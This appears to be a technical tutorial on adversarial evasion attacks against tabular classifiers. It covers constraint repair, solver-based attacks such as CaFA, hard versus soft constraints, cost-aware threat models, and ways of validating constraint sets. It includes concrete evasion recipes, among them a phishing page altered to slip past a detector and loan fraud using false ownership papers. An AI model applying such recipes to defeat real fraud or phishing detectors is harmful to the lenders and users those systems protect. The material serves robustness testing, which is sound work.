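
Repair formulas sometimes depend on each other, and applying them repeatedly can still lead to consistent values. Suppose the lender adds a fee to the amount requested and sets it at 2% of the total, so that total = requested + fee and fee = 0.02 · total. For a request of 10,000 dollars, starting with no fee, the total is 10,000 and the fee becomes 200. The total then becomes 10,200 and the fee 204, then 10,204 and 204.08. The values settle quickly because each round divides the error by 50.

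Repeatedly repairing rules that depend on each other does not always converge. The rules a = 2b and b = a − 1 have the solution a = 2, b = 1, but repair starting from b = 3 gives a = 6, b = 5, a = 10, b = 9, and the values keep growing. Removing the loop algebraically before the attack starts is safer. For the fee, substituting one equation into the other gives fee = requested · 0.02 / 0.98, which depends only on the amount requested.

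### What a repair can break

A repair enforces one rule without checking the others, so it can break them. Suppose the largest instalment in the training data is 1,200 dollars and the tester uses it as the upper limit. If the attack raises the amount to 40,000 dollars over 36 months, the repair sets the instalment to 1,328.57 dollars, which exceeds the limit. Clipping it to 1,200 violates the instalment formula again. Lowering the amount to about 36,129 dollars would satisfy both rules, but a repair that only overwrites the instalment can't do that.

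The same thing happens with immutable features. If the feature table marks the instalment as immutable, the repair overwrites a value that the attacker supposedly can't change. The software should report this conflict between the feature table and the relations before the attack begins.

The distance limit is easier to overlook. Suppose the budget is an L2 distance of 0.2 after scaling, with a range of 39,000 dollars for the amount and 1,500 for the instalment. An attack that raises the amount from 10,000 to 17,800 uses the whole budget, because 7,800 / 39,000 = 0.2. The repair then raises the instalment from 332.14 to 591.21, a further change of 0.173, and the distance becomes

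√(0.2² + 0.173²) ≈ 0.26.

CAPGD first pulls each row back within the budget and then repairs it, so the repair can push the row outside the limit. A final check tests the rules, the prediction and the distance together, and would reject this loan. Rejecting it is correct, but the attack then counts as a failure even if a slightly smaller loan would have worked.

A repaired row can still satisfy the formula after being pulled back towards the original. Shrinking the changes to the amount and instalment by the same factor gives an amount of about 15,903 dollars and an instalment of about 528 dollars, which still satisfy the formula because it is linear at a fixed rate and term. If the attack had also changed the term, the shrunken change would put the term between 36 and 60 months. Clipping each feature separately, as an L∞ limit does, can break even a linear equation.

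### Asking a solver

When rules interact in this way, a solver can handle them all at once. A satisfiability solver checks whether any values make a set of formulas true and, if so, returns an example. It tries a choice, works out the consequences, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Early satisfiability solvers handled only true-or-false statements, but newer ones such as Z3 also handle numbers. A mathematical-programming solver such as Gurobi solves the harder problem of finding valid values that minimize some quantity, such as the distance.

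In the impossible row from earlier, an attack changed 8 open accounts out of 20 to 10 out of 21. If both counts are free to vary, a satisfiability solver may return any valid pair, even 0 out of 150. A solver that minimises the total change returns 9 out of 21 or 10 out of 22, each one account away from the impossible row.

Neither kind of solver takes the classifier into account unless the query includes it. This spoiled the 2021 attempt by Simonetto and colleagues to correct PGD's rows with Gurobi, on both the botnet and the loan data. PGD had fooled the network on every botnet example, and Gurobi found a valid row within the budget for each, but none of these rows still fooled the network. The original row is itself valid and within the budget, so a search for validity alone can lead back to it.

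On the loan data, the solver rarely found even a valid row. The unaltered loans satisfy the rules, so each had at least one valid row within the budget, and the solver probably failed because it struggled with the non-linear rules. A tester can help the solver by fixing the interest rate and running one query for each loan term, which reduces the instalment formula to a constant times the amount.

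### Freeing only a few features

Ben-Tov and colleagues designed CaFA's solver step to undo as little of the attack as possible. It begins with a row that fools the model, already has valid types and categories, and differs from the original in few features. The software then proceeds as follows:

1. It joins the mined denial constraints, with constants from training rows filled in, into one large formula. It adds conditions for the permitted values and the cost limit.
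2. If the row breaks the formula, it ranks the features by how constrained they are. It holds most of them at their current values and frees the least constrained first, since these should be the easiest to change without breaking something else.
3. Z3 looks for values of the free features that satisfy everything.
4. A binary search finds the smallest number of free features that works, up to half of them.

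The binary search is sound because any solution to a query still works when one more feature is freed. At most five of the ten phishing features may be free, so three queries are enough to find the smallest number that works or to show that five is too few.

The ranking is a rule of thumb and can put the wrong features first. In the row with 10 open accounts out of 21, only the two counts are wrong. If home ownership and the amount appear in fewer rules, the software frees them first, which doesn't help, and finds a solution only when it also frees the open accounts. Z3 can then change all three, and a plain satisfiability query doesn't favor solutions that keep the first two unchanged.

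Still, the approach worked much better than the 2021 solver step. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested it on the phishing data with mined Boolean clauses in place of denial constraints. Before the solver ran, 77.7% of the rows satisfied the clauses and fooled the model, and afterwards 87.6% did. With a tuned PGD attack as the starting point, the share rose from 3.3% to 67.1%. The solver made all the rows valid in both cases, but fewer of them stopped fooling the model when the attack had left less to correct.

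The solver is also the slowest part of the system. It runs faster when the number of changed features is reduced first, and Ben-Tov and colleagues found the whole procedure about as fast as PGD. They suggest that a future version might satisfy most of the rules instead of all, or include the prediction in the query.

A solver enforces only the rules it receives. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 11 real phishing pages and tried by hand to build the pages that the altered rows described. They evaded the model with up to about 55% of them, but the solver step did no better than only changing few features. The mined rules had gaps, so a row could satisfy all of them and still describe a page that was impossible to build.

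### Refinement and guarantees in 2025

*Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues, 2025) returns to penalties but combines them with a model of realistic data. Its method, CARDIFF, alternates between a few PGD steps and a correction by a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data. Each correction moves the row towards the network's estimate of a realistic row, then takes a small gradient step to lower the penalty.

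The penalty covers six relations from the loan data and squares each error before adding them:

Φ(x) = c₁(x)² + c₂(x)² + … + c₆(x)².

Squaring makes the function smooth at zero, so the gradient shrinks as the row approaches a valid one, which reduces the overshooting described earlier. Squaring also exaggerates large errors relative to small ones. An instalment error of 16.60 dollars would add about 276 to the sum, while an error of 10 cents would add only 0.01.

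| Attack | Accuracy left after the attack | Violation Φ |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ignoring the rules | 46.6% | 29.9 |
| C-PGD, with penalties | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| CAPGD, with penalties and repair | 30.8% | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8% | 1.8 |

CARDIFF has by far the smallest violation, but its score of 1.8 means that some rows still break constraints. The score doesn't show how many, because Φ measures the size of the errors, not the share of valid rows. If Φ is an average over rows, CAPGD's 157.8 could come from a few rows with huge errors, even if most rows were valid. A low score could also come from many slightly wrong rows, with no valid ones among them. A tester who needs valid rows would still have to repair CARDIFF's output or check each row.

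Dogoulis and colleagues also note that the method needs smooth rules and a good starting point. The tester must handle if-then rules and categories in another step or replace them with smooth approximations.

*Augmented Tabular Adversarial Evasion Attacks with Constraint Satisfaction Guarantees* (Alhussien, Agrawal and Aleroud, 2025) aims for exact validity instead. Its algorithm, TCGE, works with an existing attack and applies as much of that attack's change as the rules allow. It handles linear and non-linear rules as well as correlated features. In the paper's tests on four domains, TCGE was faster and more effective than a specialised attack for constrained tables.

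The largest permitted change is easy to picture for an inequality. If an attack would raise the number of open accounts from 8 to 38 but the total number of accounts is 20, a program can allow 12 of the 30 extra accounts. The instalment formula is an equation, so any change to the amount alone breaks it. The program has to recalculate the instalment along with the amount before it can calculate how far the pair may move.

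## Deciding which constraints are hard and which are soft

After writing down the constraints, a tester must decide what happens when a row breaks one. Breaking a hard constraint makes the row invalid, while a row that breaks a soft constraint is still accepted, either with a penalty or within a stated tolerance. Papers on tabular attacks use "soft" for three different things, which makes this decision harder to follow.

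### Three uses of the word "soft"

Many attacks relax a rule only while they search. For example, a penalty-based attack may lower the loan to 9,500 dollars and correct the instalment in later steps, but the row doesn't count as a successful attack if the instalment is still wrong at the end.

The genetic search that Simonetto and colleagues published in 2021 can keep rule-breaking rows in its population for a while, but it counts a row as a success only if the total penalty is zero, within a tolerance for rounding. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses the same search and penalties against newer, pretrained models.

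In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) start each rule's weight at 1 and raise it while the rule stays broken during the search, up to a ceiling such as 10,000. They suggest that the weights can express how important or strict each rule is. This could mislead, because their success rate counts a row only if it satisfies every rule, whatever the weights. If the instalment equation had a small weight, the search would take longer to correct a wrong instalment, but the row still would not count until the instalment was corrected.

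The weights help the search. With 300 steps, this attack succeeded on 45.2% of Lending Club loans, against 19.4% for the genetic search. With 625 steps and a population ten times as large, the genetic search succeeded more often, on 69.4% of loans against 56.6% for this attack.

In database research, a soft rule is one that some genuine rows break. Ben-Tov and colleagues mine such rules with a 1% allowance for violations, so that they don't lose a useful rule because of one malformed record. On loan data, an algorithm might find that borrowers who rent ask for at most 35,000 dollars, with one exception in 200. If the borrower in the example, who rents, asks for 36,000 dollars, the row breaks this rule but may be genuine.

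CaFA allows exceptions to a rule only during mining. Its solver then makes each changed row satisfy all the mined rules, and its feasible success rate counts only rows that do, so the attacker must obey even rules that some genuine customers break. On the bank marketing data, the 5,000 rules in the main experiments together reject 11.7% of genuine test rows, because the small share of exceptions allowed for each rule adds up across rules.

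A soft constraint can also describe a preference, such as an attacker's wish to spend little and attract no attention. Opening one more account costs less than buying false ownership papers, but both can lead to a valid row. Dyrmishi and colleagues likewise list plausibility separately from feasibility. Their example is a raised income that no longer fits the applicant's job or expenses, which could arouse suspicion in a manual review.

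| What is soft | Example on the loan | Does the row count as valid? |
|---|---|---|
| The search, through a penalty | The amount is 9,500 dollars and the instalment is still 332.14 | No |
| A mined rule with known exceptions | A borrower who rents asks for 36,000 dollars | It should, but a check like CaFA's rejects it |
| A preference for cheap or inconspicuous changes | The borrower buys false ownership papers | Yes, at a price |

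An equation is therefore still a hard constraint even if the attack handles it with a penalty. Only the other two rows of the table describe soft constraints.

### Asking where a rule comes from

Four questions, asked in this order, are enough for most rules.

1. Does the rule follow from a definition or from arithmetic? Then it is hard. No real loan can break it, whether or not anyone checks.
2. Does a law or a system check stop the row before the model's decision takes effect? Then it is hard for that system. A law that only punishes people afterwards doesn't qualify. Fraud is illegal, but fraudulent applications still arrive, so the risk of punishment belongs under the last question.
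3. Is the rule only a regularity in the data? Then it is soft. The tester can state an allowance or run the test with and without the rule.
4. Does the rule describe what an attacker would find expensive, risky or inconvenient? Then it needs a cost.

The order of the questions matters because some rules fit more than one description. The $40,000 loan limit may be both the lender's policy and the largest amount in the training data. If the lender's software enforces it, it is hard under the second question. A maximum of 150 total accounts comes only from the data, so it is soft.

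TabularBench illustrates the reasoning behind the second question. Simonetto and colleagues describe a monitoring system that quarantines and rejects any input in which it detects a violation. An attacker gains nothing from a row that breaks this system's rules, even if the rules are arbitrary. But this holds only for rules the system checks, and the tester's own file may include others, so a tester should ask the people who run the system for the list.

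Here are the answers for six rules. The income limit is invented.

| Rule | Source | Setting | Effect of the wrong setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instalment follows from amount, rate and term | Arithmetic | Hard | If soft, the test counts loans that cannot exist |
| A 36-month loan is at most 30,000 dollars | A check in the lender's software | Hard | If soft, the test counts applications that the software would block |
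| The loan is at most half the borrower's yearly income | A guideline that loan officers may waive | Soft | If hard, the test misses loans that officers approve as exceptions |
| Total accounts are at most 150 | The largest value in the training data | Soft | If hard, the test rejects a genuine borrower with 151 |
| Students are under 36 | A regularity among bank clients | Soft | If hard, the test leaves out older students |
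| A borrower who rents does not pose as an owner | The trouble and expense of false papers | Cost | If hard, the model seems immune to a cheap lie |

The wording of a rule isn't enough to tell whether it is hard or soft. Dyrmishi and colleagues give two examples of dependencies between features: total debt equals mortgage debt plus credit card debt, and a loan should not exceed a certain percentage of income. The first is hard because it is arithmetic, but the second is a policy, which is hard only if the lender applies it without exceptions.

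The full student rule, from the bank marketing data, requires students to be single and at most 35. Ben-Tov and colleagues report that 99.8% of clients satisfy it, but that includes every client who isn't a student, because the rule doesn't restrict them. If one client in 50 is a student, the 0.2% who break the rule are a tenth of all students. Before making an if-then rule hard, a tester should calculate the share of exceptions among the rows that meet its condition.

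Ben-Tov and colleagues nevertheless use this rule as ground truth. They alter genuine rows to violate it, then score the mined rules lower for accepting the altered rows. But a bank could have a 40-year-old student as a client, even if that is unusual.

### Regularities that papers treat as hard

Simonetto and colleagues use the minimum and maximum values in the training data as strict bounds. This is defensible for the Lending Club data because the bounds exclude very few genuine loans. Other papers set much tighter limits.

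For two datasets from water plants, Nishad and colleagues relied entirely on rules learned from the data. They looked for a weighted sum of the sensor readings that stays close to zero in normal operation. A changed row had to keep this sum below its average in normal operation plus one standard deviation. If the sum is normally distributed, about 16% of readings from normal operation exceed that limit. The limit is also one-sided, so a row with a large negative sum passes.

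*Active Tabular Augmentation via Policy-Guided Diffusion Inpainting* (2026) applies what it calls a hard feasibility check, which includes limiting each numeric feature to the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data. This limit is reasonable for generating extra training rows, which is the paper's purpose, because losing some unusual but genuine rows does little harm. It would be a poor choice for a robustness test, since an attacker may well look for weaknesses among unusual rows.

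### Putting a price on changes

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that distance is the wrong limit for tables. Someone who raises a fraudulent payment from 200 to 2,000 dollars doesn't care whether the change is small. What matters is how much it costs and how much it brings in. They still require the changed row x′ to be feasible, but they replace the distance limit with one of two conditions:

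c(x, x′) ≤ ε  or  g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ.

Here c is the cost of turning the original row x into x′, and g is the attacker's gain if the changed row succeeds. The left condition keeps the cost within a budget ε, now in dollars. The right one requires a profit of at least τ.

For a dataset of home-loan applications, Kireev and colleagues assumed the following costs.

| Change | Assumed cost |
|---|---|
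| Weekday or hour of the application | $0.10 |
| Income | $1 for each extra dollar |
| Phone number | $10 |
| Documents that can change temporarily, such as car ownership | $100 |
| Forged documents or a lasting change of status, such as a fake diploma | $1,000 |
| Halving the gap between a credit score and its maximum | $10,000 |

The last cost is for "piggybacking", in which the applicant pays someone with a good credit record to share a credit account. Raising a score from 0.5 to 0.75 costs as much as raising it from 0.9 to 0.95, because each change halves the gap to 1. A distance limit would treat the first change as five times as large.

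Their list prices a change of housing type at 100 dollars. On the example loan, a renter who poses as an owner, takes the 10,000 dollars and never repays would therefore make a profit of 9,900 dollars. An L2 budget of 0.5 would exclude this attack, along with any other change of a one-hot category. Kireev and colleagues set the attacker's gain equal to the amount of credit, which is right for a fraudster, but a borrower who exaggerates to get approval and then repays the loan gains far less.

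The same calculation can account for plausibility. Kireev and colleagues suggest subtracting the attacker's expected loss due to detection. If the lender has a 20% chance of spotting the false papers and refusing the loan, the expected gain falls to 8,000 dollars and the profit to 7,900. The suspicious row is still valid, but the attacker has less reason to use it.

However, charging for a change can't replace a rule that defines how features are related. If an attack could set the instalment to an inconsistent 330 dollars for a fee of 1,000, it would report a profit of 9,000 on a loan that can't exist. Kireev and colleagues sidestep this problem by avoiding features that depend on each other. A tester of the example lender can't do that without giving up changes to the loan amount, so the instalment equation has to remain a separate hard rule. CaFA and *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*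 separate hard rules from the cost of changes in this way, although CaFA measures the size and number of changes instead of a dollar cost.

The approach's main weakness is that someone has to estimate the costs. Kireev and colleagues point out that a defence designed for certain costs also holds against attackers whose real costs are higher, so guessing low is safer. Guessing too high can be expensive. In their experiments, attackers with much larger budgets than the defender had assumed still made high profits. On the home-loan data, training a model against attackers with a fixed budget sometimes raised the profit of attackers who adjusted their spending to what they stood to gain.

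### What the two mistakes do to a result

Making a regularity hard excludes possible attacks, and the scoring can turn those exclusions into apparent safety. TabularBench replaces an invalid row with its original, which the model classified correctly, and counts the attack as a failure. Suppose an attack on 1,000 correctly classified loans fools the model on 400, and 120 of the successful rows exceed half the borrower's yearly income. If the income limit is soft, the model keeps 60% accuracy. If it is hard, the same rows give 72%, although the model is the same and a loan officer might have approved some of those 120 loans. (An attack that knew about the limit might find other valid rows for some of them, which would narrow the gap.)

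If a constraint that is true by definition is made soft, impossible rows can count as successful attacks. AURORA, the testing tool by Silva and colleagues, gives an attack's success rate less weight when the attack's rows are far from the originals, instead of rejecting invalid rows. The rate keeps its full weight up to a threshold distance, which is 2 for each categorical feature plus the medians of the scaled numeric features. A broken one-hot group adds to the distance only if the distance already exceeds the threshold.

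This discount would not apply to the altered loan from the start, which has −1 open accounts and home ownership stored as (0.9, 0.1, 0). Its distance is about 2.11, with 2 from the two changed category columns and about 0.11 from the numeric changes. The threshold is 2 for home ownership plus the medians, and a median loan of 10,000 dollars alone adds 0.23, so the distance is below the threshold. An attack that typically produced rows like this one would therefore keep its full success rate.

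The discount works better on severely invalid rows. It cut the 81.8% rate of the unconstrained HopSkipJump attack to 0.12%. But discounting failed attacks doesn't show how well an attack that follows the rules would do. In the worst-case evaluation, the model scored 73 out of 100 for robustness against attacks that ignored the category rules and 13 against attacks that followed them. Silva and colleagues warn that the higher score could lead a user to misjudge the model as robust.

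Treating a regularity as a hard constraint is easier to miss than treating a real constraint as soft, because the attacks that the false rule excludes never appear in the output. Impossible rows that count as successes do appear there, and a loan officer can spot them. A doubtful rule should therefore start out soft when a test is meant to decide whether a model is safe to use.

### Reporting disputed rules under both settings

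Some rules will remain in dispute because nobody can say whether the system enforces them or how many exceptions exist. The best solution is to report two results, a strict one that treats all the disputed rules as hard and a lenient one that leaves them out. Definitions and confirmed system checks stay hard in both.

Suppose the attack finds a valid, misclassified row for 180 of 1,000 loans under the strict setting and for 240 under the lenient one. The 180 successes don't depend on how the disputed rules are settled. For the other 60, the tester can restore one disputed rule at a time and count how many successes disappear. If restoring the income limit alone removes 55 of them, it makes sense to ask the lending department about that limit before the rule on students' ages.

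The tester should rerun the attack for each setting instead of filtering a single set of rows. The tester should also count every success under the strict setting in the lenient total, since a row that satisfies all the rules also satisfies any subset of them. Otherwise, randomness in the search could make the model look more vulnerable under the strict rules than under the lenient ones.

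## Testing the constraint set on real data

A constraint set can wrongly reject rows that could exist or accept rows that could not. Before judging any attack, a tester should run the rules on genuine rows, check whether the set rejects rows made to break known rules, and build some of the altered objects for real.

### Running every rule on untouched rows

The easiest test is to count how many unmodified rows of real data break each rule. A limit copied from the training data will always hold on that data, so the tester should use rows that were not used to write the rules.

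A rule that follows from a definition or arithmetic should hold on every row. When it doesn't, the pattern of failures usually points to the cause. The examples below are invented.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Example on the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all rows fail by a wide margin | Wrong units | The column holds a yearly rate of 12%, and the formula treats it as monthly and gives 1,220.64 dollars instead of 332.14 |
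| Nearly all rows fail by a tiny amount | Rounding | The formula gives 332.1431 dollars and the lender recorded 332.14 |
| Failing rows share an odd value | A missing-value code | Total accounts is −1 for applicants whose file was unavailable |
| Failures come from one period or source | A recording fault | All the bad instalments date from one week |
| Failures are scattered and the rows look ordinary | A false rule | Some borrowers skip the first payment and pay more each month afterwards |

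*Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guan and Liu, 2026) describes a system in which language models propose rules for a table and a program tests each rule on every row. One of its datasets, on phishing pages, mixes units. It stores the shares of internal and external links as fractions from 0 to 1, but the same shares for images and other media as percentages from 0 to 100. A tester who limits the two media shares to a total of 1 will reject almost every page that contains media, so the mistake is easy to spot. The opposite mistake, limiting the two link shares to a total of 100, causes no failures, but a perfect pass rate doesn't show that the rule is useful, since it would also accept a page whose link shares add up to 150%.

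Rounding errors have a predictable size, so larger errors need another explanation. Zhao and colleagues allow a difference of only 10⁻⁹ in equations between basketball statistics, which works when a computer derived one column from the others. For the loan, rounding the instalment to the cent causes errors of up to half a cent. If the lender also rounds the monthly rate to two decimals of a percentage point, the error can reach about 29 cents on a $10,000 loan and $1.15 on a $40,000 loan.

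Missing-value codes can cause false passes as well as false failures. In a dataset of home-equity credit applications, Zhao and colleagues found 588 rows with the same code in all 23 predictor columns. Such a row satisfies "open accounts ≤ total accounts" because the two values are equal. A row with 8 open accounts and a code of −1 for the total breaks the rule only because the total is missing. If the deployed model will receive such rows, the rule needs an exception for the code.

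In another 787 rows of that dataset, the total number of credit accounts was smaller than one of the counts it should include. Zhao and colleagues removed these rows as inconsistent, which is reasonable when the aim is to train a generator on clean data. Removing them before testing the rule would be circular, because the rule would then hold on every remaining row. The 787 rows are 8% of those left after removing the missing rows, which is a high violation rate for a rule that should follow from definitions. A tester should first check whether the total and its parts count the same kinds of account.

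Deleting rows is easier to justify in their steel plant data. On one day, 47 of 50 consecutive readings show zero carbon dioxide emissions, even though the electricity use recorded with them implies a positive value. The violations all fall within twelve hours, which suggests that the readings are wrong rather than the constraint.

When real data violates a rule, it is sometimes unclear whether the rule or the data is wrong. Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote a rule for their phishing data that requires two shares of links to add up to at most 1, and 99.9% of about 10,000 pages satisfy it. The remaining pages contain errors if the two shares never count the same link, but the rule is false if a link can belong to both.

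### What a perfect pass rate leaves open

A rule may be false even if every row in the data satisfies it. Zhao and colleagues call such a result "empirical consistency, not semantic correctness". When a rule holds on all n rows of a random sample, the true share of exceptions could be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, or 0.2% for 1,500 rows.

For an if-then rule, n counts only the rows that meet the condition. If a sample of 1,500 clients includes 30 students, a rule that holds for all 30 could still be false for a tenth of all students. Zhao and colleagues calculate the share of failures in this way for rules about categories. They also discard any such rule that applies to fewer than 0.5% of rows.

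Unmodified rows can't test rules about change. The rule "the interest rate must keep its original value" compares a changed row with its original, so an unmodified row always passes. Testing the rule that total accounts can only rise requires two records of the same borrower, perhaps from credit files six months apart. If the credit bureau deletes closed accounts after some years, the recorded total can fall without fraud, and the rule needs correcting.

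### How small allowances add up

Suppose a tester has twelve rules and keeps each one because only 1% of genuine rows break it. If the rules fail independently, the chance that a genuine row satisfies all twelve is

0.99¹² ≈ 0.886,

so the set rejects about 11% of genuine rows. With 50 such rules it would reject 39%, and with 100 it would reject 63%.

Independence is an assumption, and the true rejection rate depends on how much the rules' exceptions overlap. The set rejects 1% of genuine rows if the same rows break all twelve rules, and 12% if no row breaks more than one. To reject at most 1% in total, whatever the overlap, a tester can let each rule reject about 0.08%.

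In the bank data, 88.3% of clients satisfied all 5,000 denial constraints that Ben-Tov and colleagues used. If each constraint had independently failed for the full 1% of clients allowed, almost no clients would have passed, since 0.99⁵⁰⁰⁰ is practically zero. Most of the constraints must therefore fail far less often than 1%, or the same unusual clients must break many of them.

Counting how many rules each rejected row breaks can distinguish between these explanations. If a few rows break hundreds of rules each, the tester should examine those rows first. If most rejected rows break only one rule each, the tester should start with the rules that cause the most rejections.

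### Breaking known rules on purpose

A rule set with no rules accepts every genuine row, so a tester also needs to check whether the set rejects impossible ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues call a set complete if every row that could exist satisfies it, and sound if every row that satisfies it could exist. (Zhao and colleagues instead call a rule sound if nearly all genuine rows satisfy it.) Measuring either property exactly would require a list of all possible rows, so Ben-Tov and colleagues estimate both from a sample.

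The estimate of soundness needs some rules that the tester already trusts, which they call golden constraints. Let X be the test rows, C the test rows that satisfy Ω, and G the golden constraints. For a row x in C and a rule g in G, let x_g be a copy of x that the tester has altered to break g. Then

completeness = |C| / |X|

soundness = (number of pairs x, g for which x_g violates Ω) / (|C| · |G|)

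F1 = 2 · completeness · soundness / (completeness + soundness).

The bars stand for the number of items in a set. The soundness test uses only rows that satisfied Ω before the change, because a row that already violated Ω would otherwise count as a detected violation. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it is low if either score is low.

Suppose a tester has 200 genuine loans, of which 190 satisfy Ω. Completeness is 190/200 = 95%. The tester trusts two rules, "open accounts ≤ total accounts" and the instalment formula. From each of the 190 loans, the tester makes one copy that breaks the first rule and another that breaks the second, which gives 380 impossible loans. If Ω rejects all 190 copies with wrong account counts but only 95 of those with wrong instalments, soundness is 285/380 = 75%, and F1 is 84%. The tester should also report the share of rejected rows for each rule, because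 the average doesn't show that half the wrong instalments pass.

### The bank results

For the bank data, Ben-Tov and colleagues used four golden constraints that Daniel Deutch and Nave Frost had written down in 2019.

| Rule | Clients who satisfy it |
|---|---|
| If the bank has not contacted a client before, the earlier outcome is "unknown" | 100.0% |
| The earlier outcome is "unknown" exactly when the bank has not contacted the client before | 100.0% |
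| Students are single and at most 35 | 99.8% |
| Administrative staff have secondary education | 100.0% |

To break a rule, the software negates it and draws a random value that satisfies the negation. It might change the earlier outcome to "success" for a client the bank has never contacted. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested several mined rule sets this way on 1,500 clients whose rows were not used to mine the rules.

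| Rule set | Number of rules | Completeness | Soundness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses mined with Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% | 14.7% |
| Denial constraints | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| Denial constraints | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% | 81.2% |
| Denial constraints | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100.0% | 25.2% |

The clauses reject almost no genuine clients, but they also accept 92 of every 100 altered ones. A hundred denial constraints do about as well as the 51,000 clauses, so the number of rules is a poor guide to the quality of a set. The largest set combines 7,000 denial constraints with 500 training rows each. It rejects every altered row, but also about 1,280 of the 1,500 genuine clients.

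Completeness and soundness trade off because a row must satisfy every rule. Adding a rule can only shrink the set of accepted rows, so completeness can fall but never rise. Excluding impossible rows generally raises soundness, but the soundness estimate can occasionally fall because a new rule also changes which genuine rows are used in the test. A rule that is true by definition improves soundness without rejecting genuine rows, so the trade-off mainly affects mined rules.

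Ben-Tov and colleagues chose the set of 5,000 constraints because it had the highest F1. It still rejects about one genuine client in nine and accepts one altered client in four. Its F1 was measured on the same 1,500 clients they used to compare the sets, so it is probably a little too high for new clients. But a set of that size also scored about best on the phishing data.

F1 gives completeness and soundness equal weight, which may not suit a test's purpose. A bank that wants to know the worst an attacker could do should worry more about constraints that exclude possible rows. If the bank will use the results to decide whether to pay for a defence, counting impossible rows as successful attacks may be the worse error.

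The choice of constraint set also greatly affects how strong an attack appears. With the same model and attack method, CaFA's success rate on the bank data was about 78% under a rule set whose F1 was 13%, and about 30% under a stricter one whose F1 was 80%. Some of the lost successes were presumably impossible rows, but the stricter set also excludes some genuine clients, so neither figure can be taken as the model's true vulnerability.

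### What the soundness score can miss

Measured soundness depends on rules that someone already knew. A tester who is sure of the four bank rules can add them to Ω, which raises measured soundness to 100% but doesn't make the set better at finding unknown errors. The measurement is useful only if the rules that the mining software never received are representative of rules that nobody has written down.

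Four rules are a small sample for that purpose. They mention six of the 11 columns, so the score doesn't directly measure errors in the other five. The first rule is also half of the second, so the link between previous contacts and their outcome gets extra weight in the average. The fourth rule, like the one about students, is surely only a regularity, even though every row passes it, because an administrator may have a university degree.

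Random values can also make the test too easy. In an earlier example, a rule based on two training loans accepted any instalment between 328.82 and 335.46 dollars for the 10,000-dollar loan. If a tester draws wrong instalments at random between 0 and 1,500 dollars, the rule rejects 99.6% of them and seems nearly perfect. Yet it accepts 330 dollars, the wrong instalment in the altered loan. The tester should therefore also break rules by small amounts, about the size of the changes an attack makes.

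Zhao and colleagues control the alteration more tightly. They start from a row that satisfies all their known rules and change one cell. They keep the altered row only if it breaks the rule under test and still satisfies all the others, so an unrelated known violation can't explain a rejection. They pair each altered row with its valid original and count both false alarms and missed errors.

One person proposed candidate rules from the documentation, and another independently reviewed whether each was meaningful, held on nearly all rows and applied to enough of them. The system had no access to these known rules. The table gives the share of altered rows that the system's own rules rejected, for each language model used to propose those rules.

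| Kind of rule | Known rules | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear inequalities | 17 | 83.3% | 91.9% |
| Equations | 12 | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Rules about categories | 13 | 97.4% | 96.3% |

These scores aren't directly comparable with the bank results, because the data and the known rules differ. They suggest that column descriptions help, since the models used those descriptions to propose rules. When the same models had to write their rules in one attempt, without testing them on the table, they caught only 68.4% and 63.3% of the broken inequalities.

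Someone who writes rules by hand can use the idea of hidden rules. A colleague who hasn't seen Ω lists impossible loans, and the tester counts how many of them Ω accepts. A loan officer might include a loan that began before the borrower turned 18, which rules about instalments and account counts would miss.

### Building the object

A vector can satisfy every known rule and still describe something that nobody can make. The most direct test is to try to make it, as Ben-Tov and colleagues did with 11 phishing pages from PhishTank, a public archive of reported phishing sites.

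The phishing dataset came without the program that computes its features, so the researchers wrote their own. For each page, they calculated the features and ran an attack on the resulting vector. They then recorded whether they could edit the page's web address and code to match the altered vector.

One recipe called for three changes:

| Feature | Original page | Altered page |
|---|---|---|
| Characters in the web address | 112 | 113 |
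| Digits in the web address | 15 | 14 |
| Page uses the "mailto" function | No | Yes |

The address needed one more character and one fewer digit. The last change was to put "mailto" inside code that the page never runs. The page looked and worked as before, but the classifier no longer flagged it as phishing.

This recipe is possible because the feature only records whether the email function appears in the code. An expert might have ruled it out because the page sends stolen passwords to a server and has no reason to send email. Building the object can therefore expose rules that are too strict as well as missing rules.

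The best versions of the attack succeeded on up to six of the 11 pages (about 55%). With so few pages, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 23% to 83%. Ordinary PGD did much worse. Adding type and range constraints helped immediately, because they excluded impossible values such as a web address with a fractional number of characters.

The mined denial constraints missed the finer relations between shares of links, and enforcing them gave no gain over limiting the number of features changed. Limiting the changes probably works because the original page is real, so the values the attack leaves unchanged still fit together, including in ways that no rule describes. Changing one feature can break only the relations that involve it.

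A tester can run the same test on the loan example if the lender has a test copy of its application system. Suppose an attack lowers the amount to 9,500 dollars and raises the total accounts from 20 to 21. The tester submits an application for 9,500 dollars with a test credit file that includes a newly opened account, lets the software compute the features, and compares them with the attack's vector. The new account may also lower the borrower's average account age, which the attack left unchanged. Whether the attack succeeds depends on the classifier's decision on the computed vector.

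### Why satisfying Ω is evidence and not proof

Every real object satisfies a correct Ω, but an impossible vector may satisfy it too, if Ω lacks the rule that would exclude it.

How likely an accepted row is to be possible depends on both scores and on the share of impossible rows among those checked. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 rows, of which 900 are impossible, and the rules perform as they did in the bank test. The 5,000 denial constraints would accept about 224 of the impossible rows and 88 of the 100 possible ones, so 72% of the accepted rows would still be impossible. The 51,000 clauses would accept about 829 impossible rows and 99 possible ones, so 89% of the accepted rows would be impossible, compared with 90% before the check.

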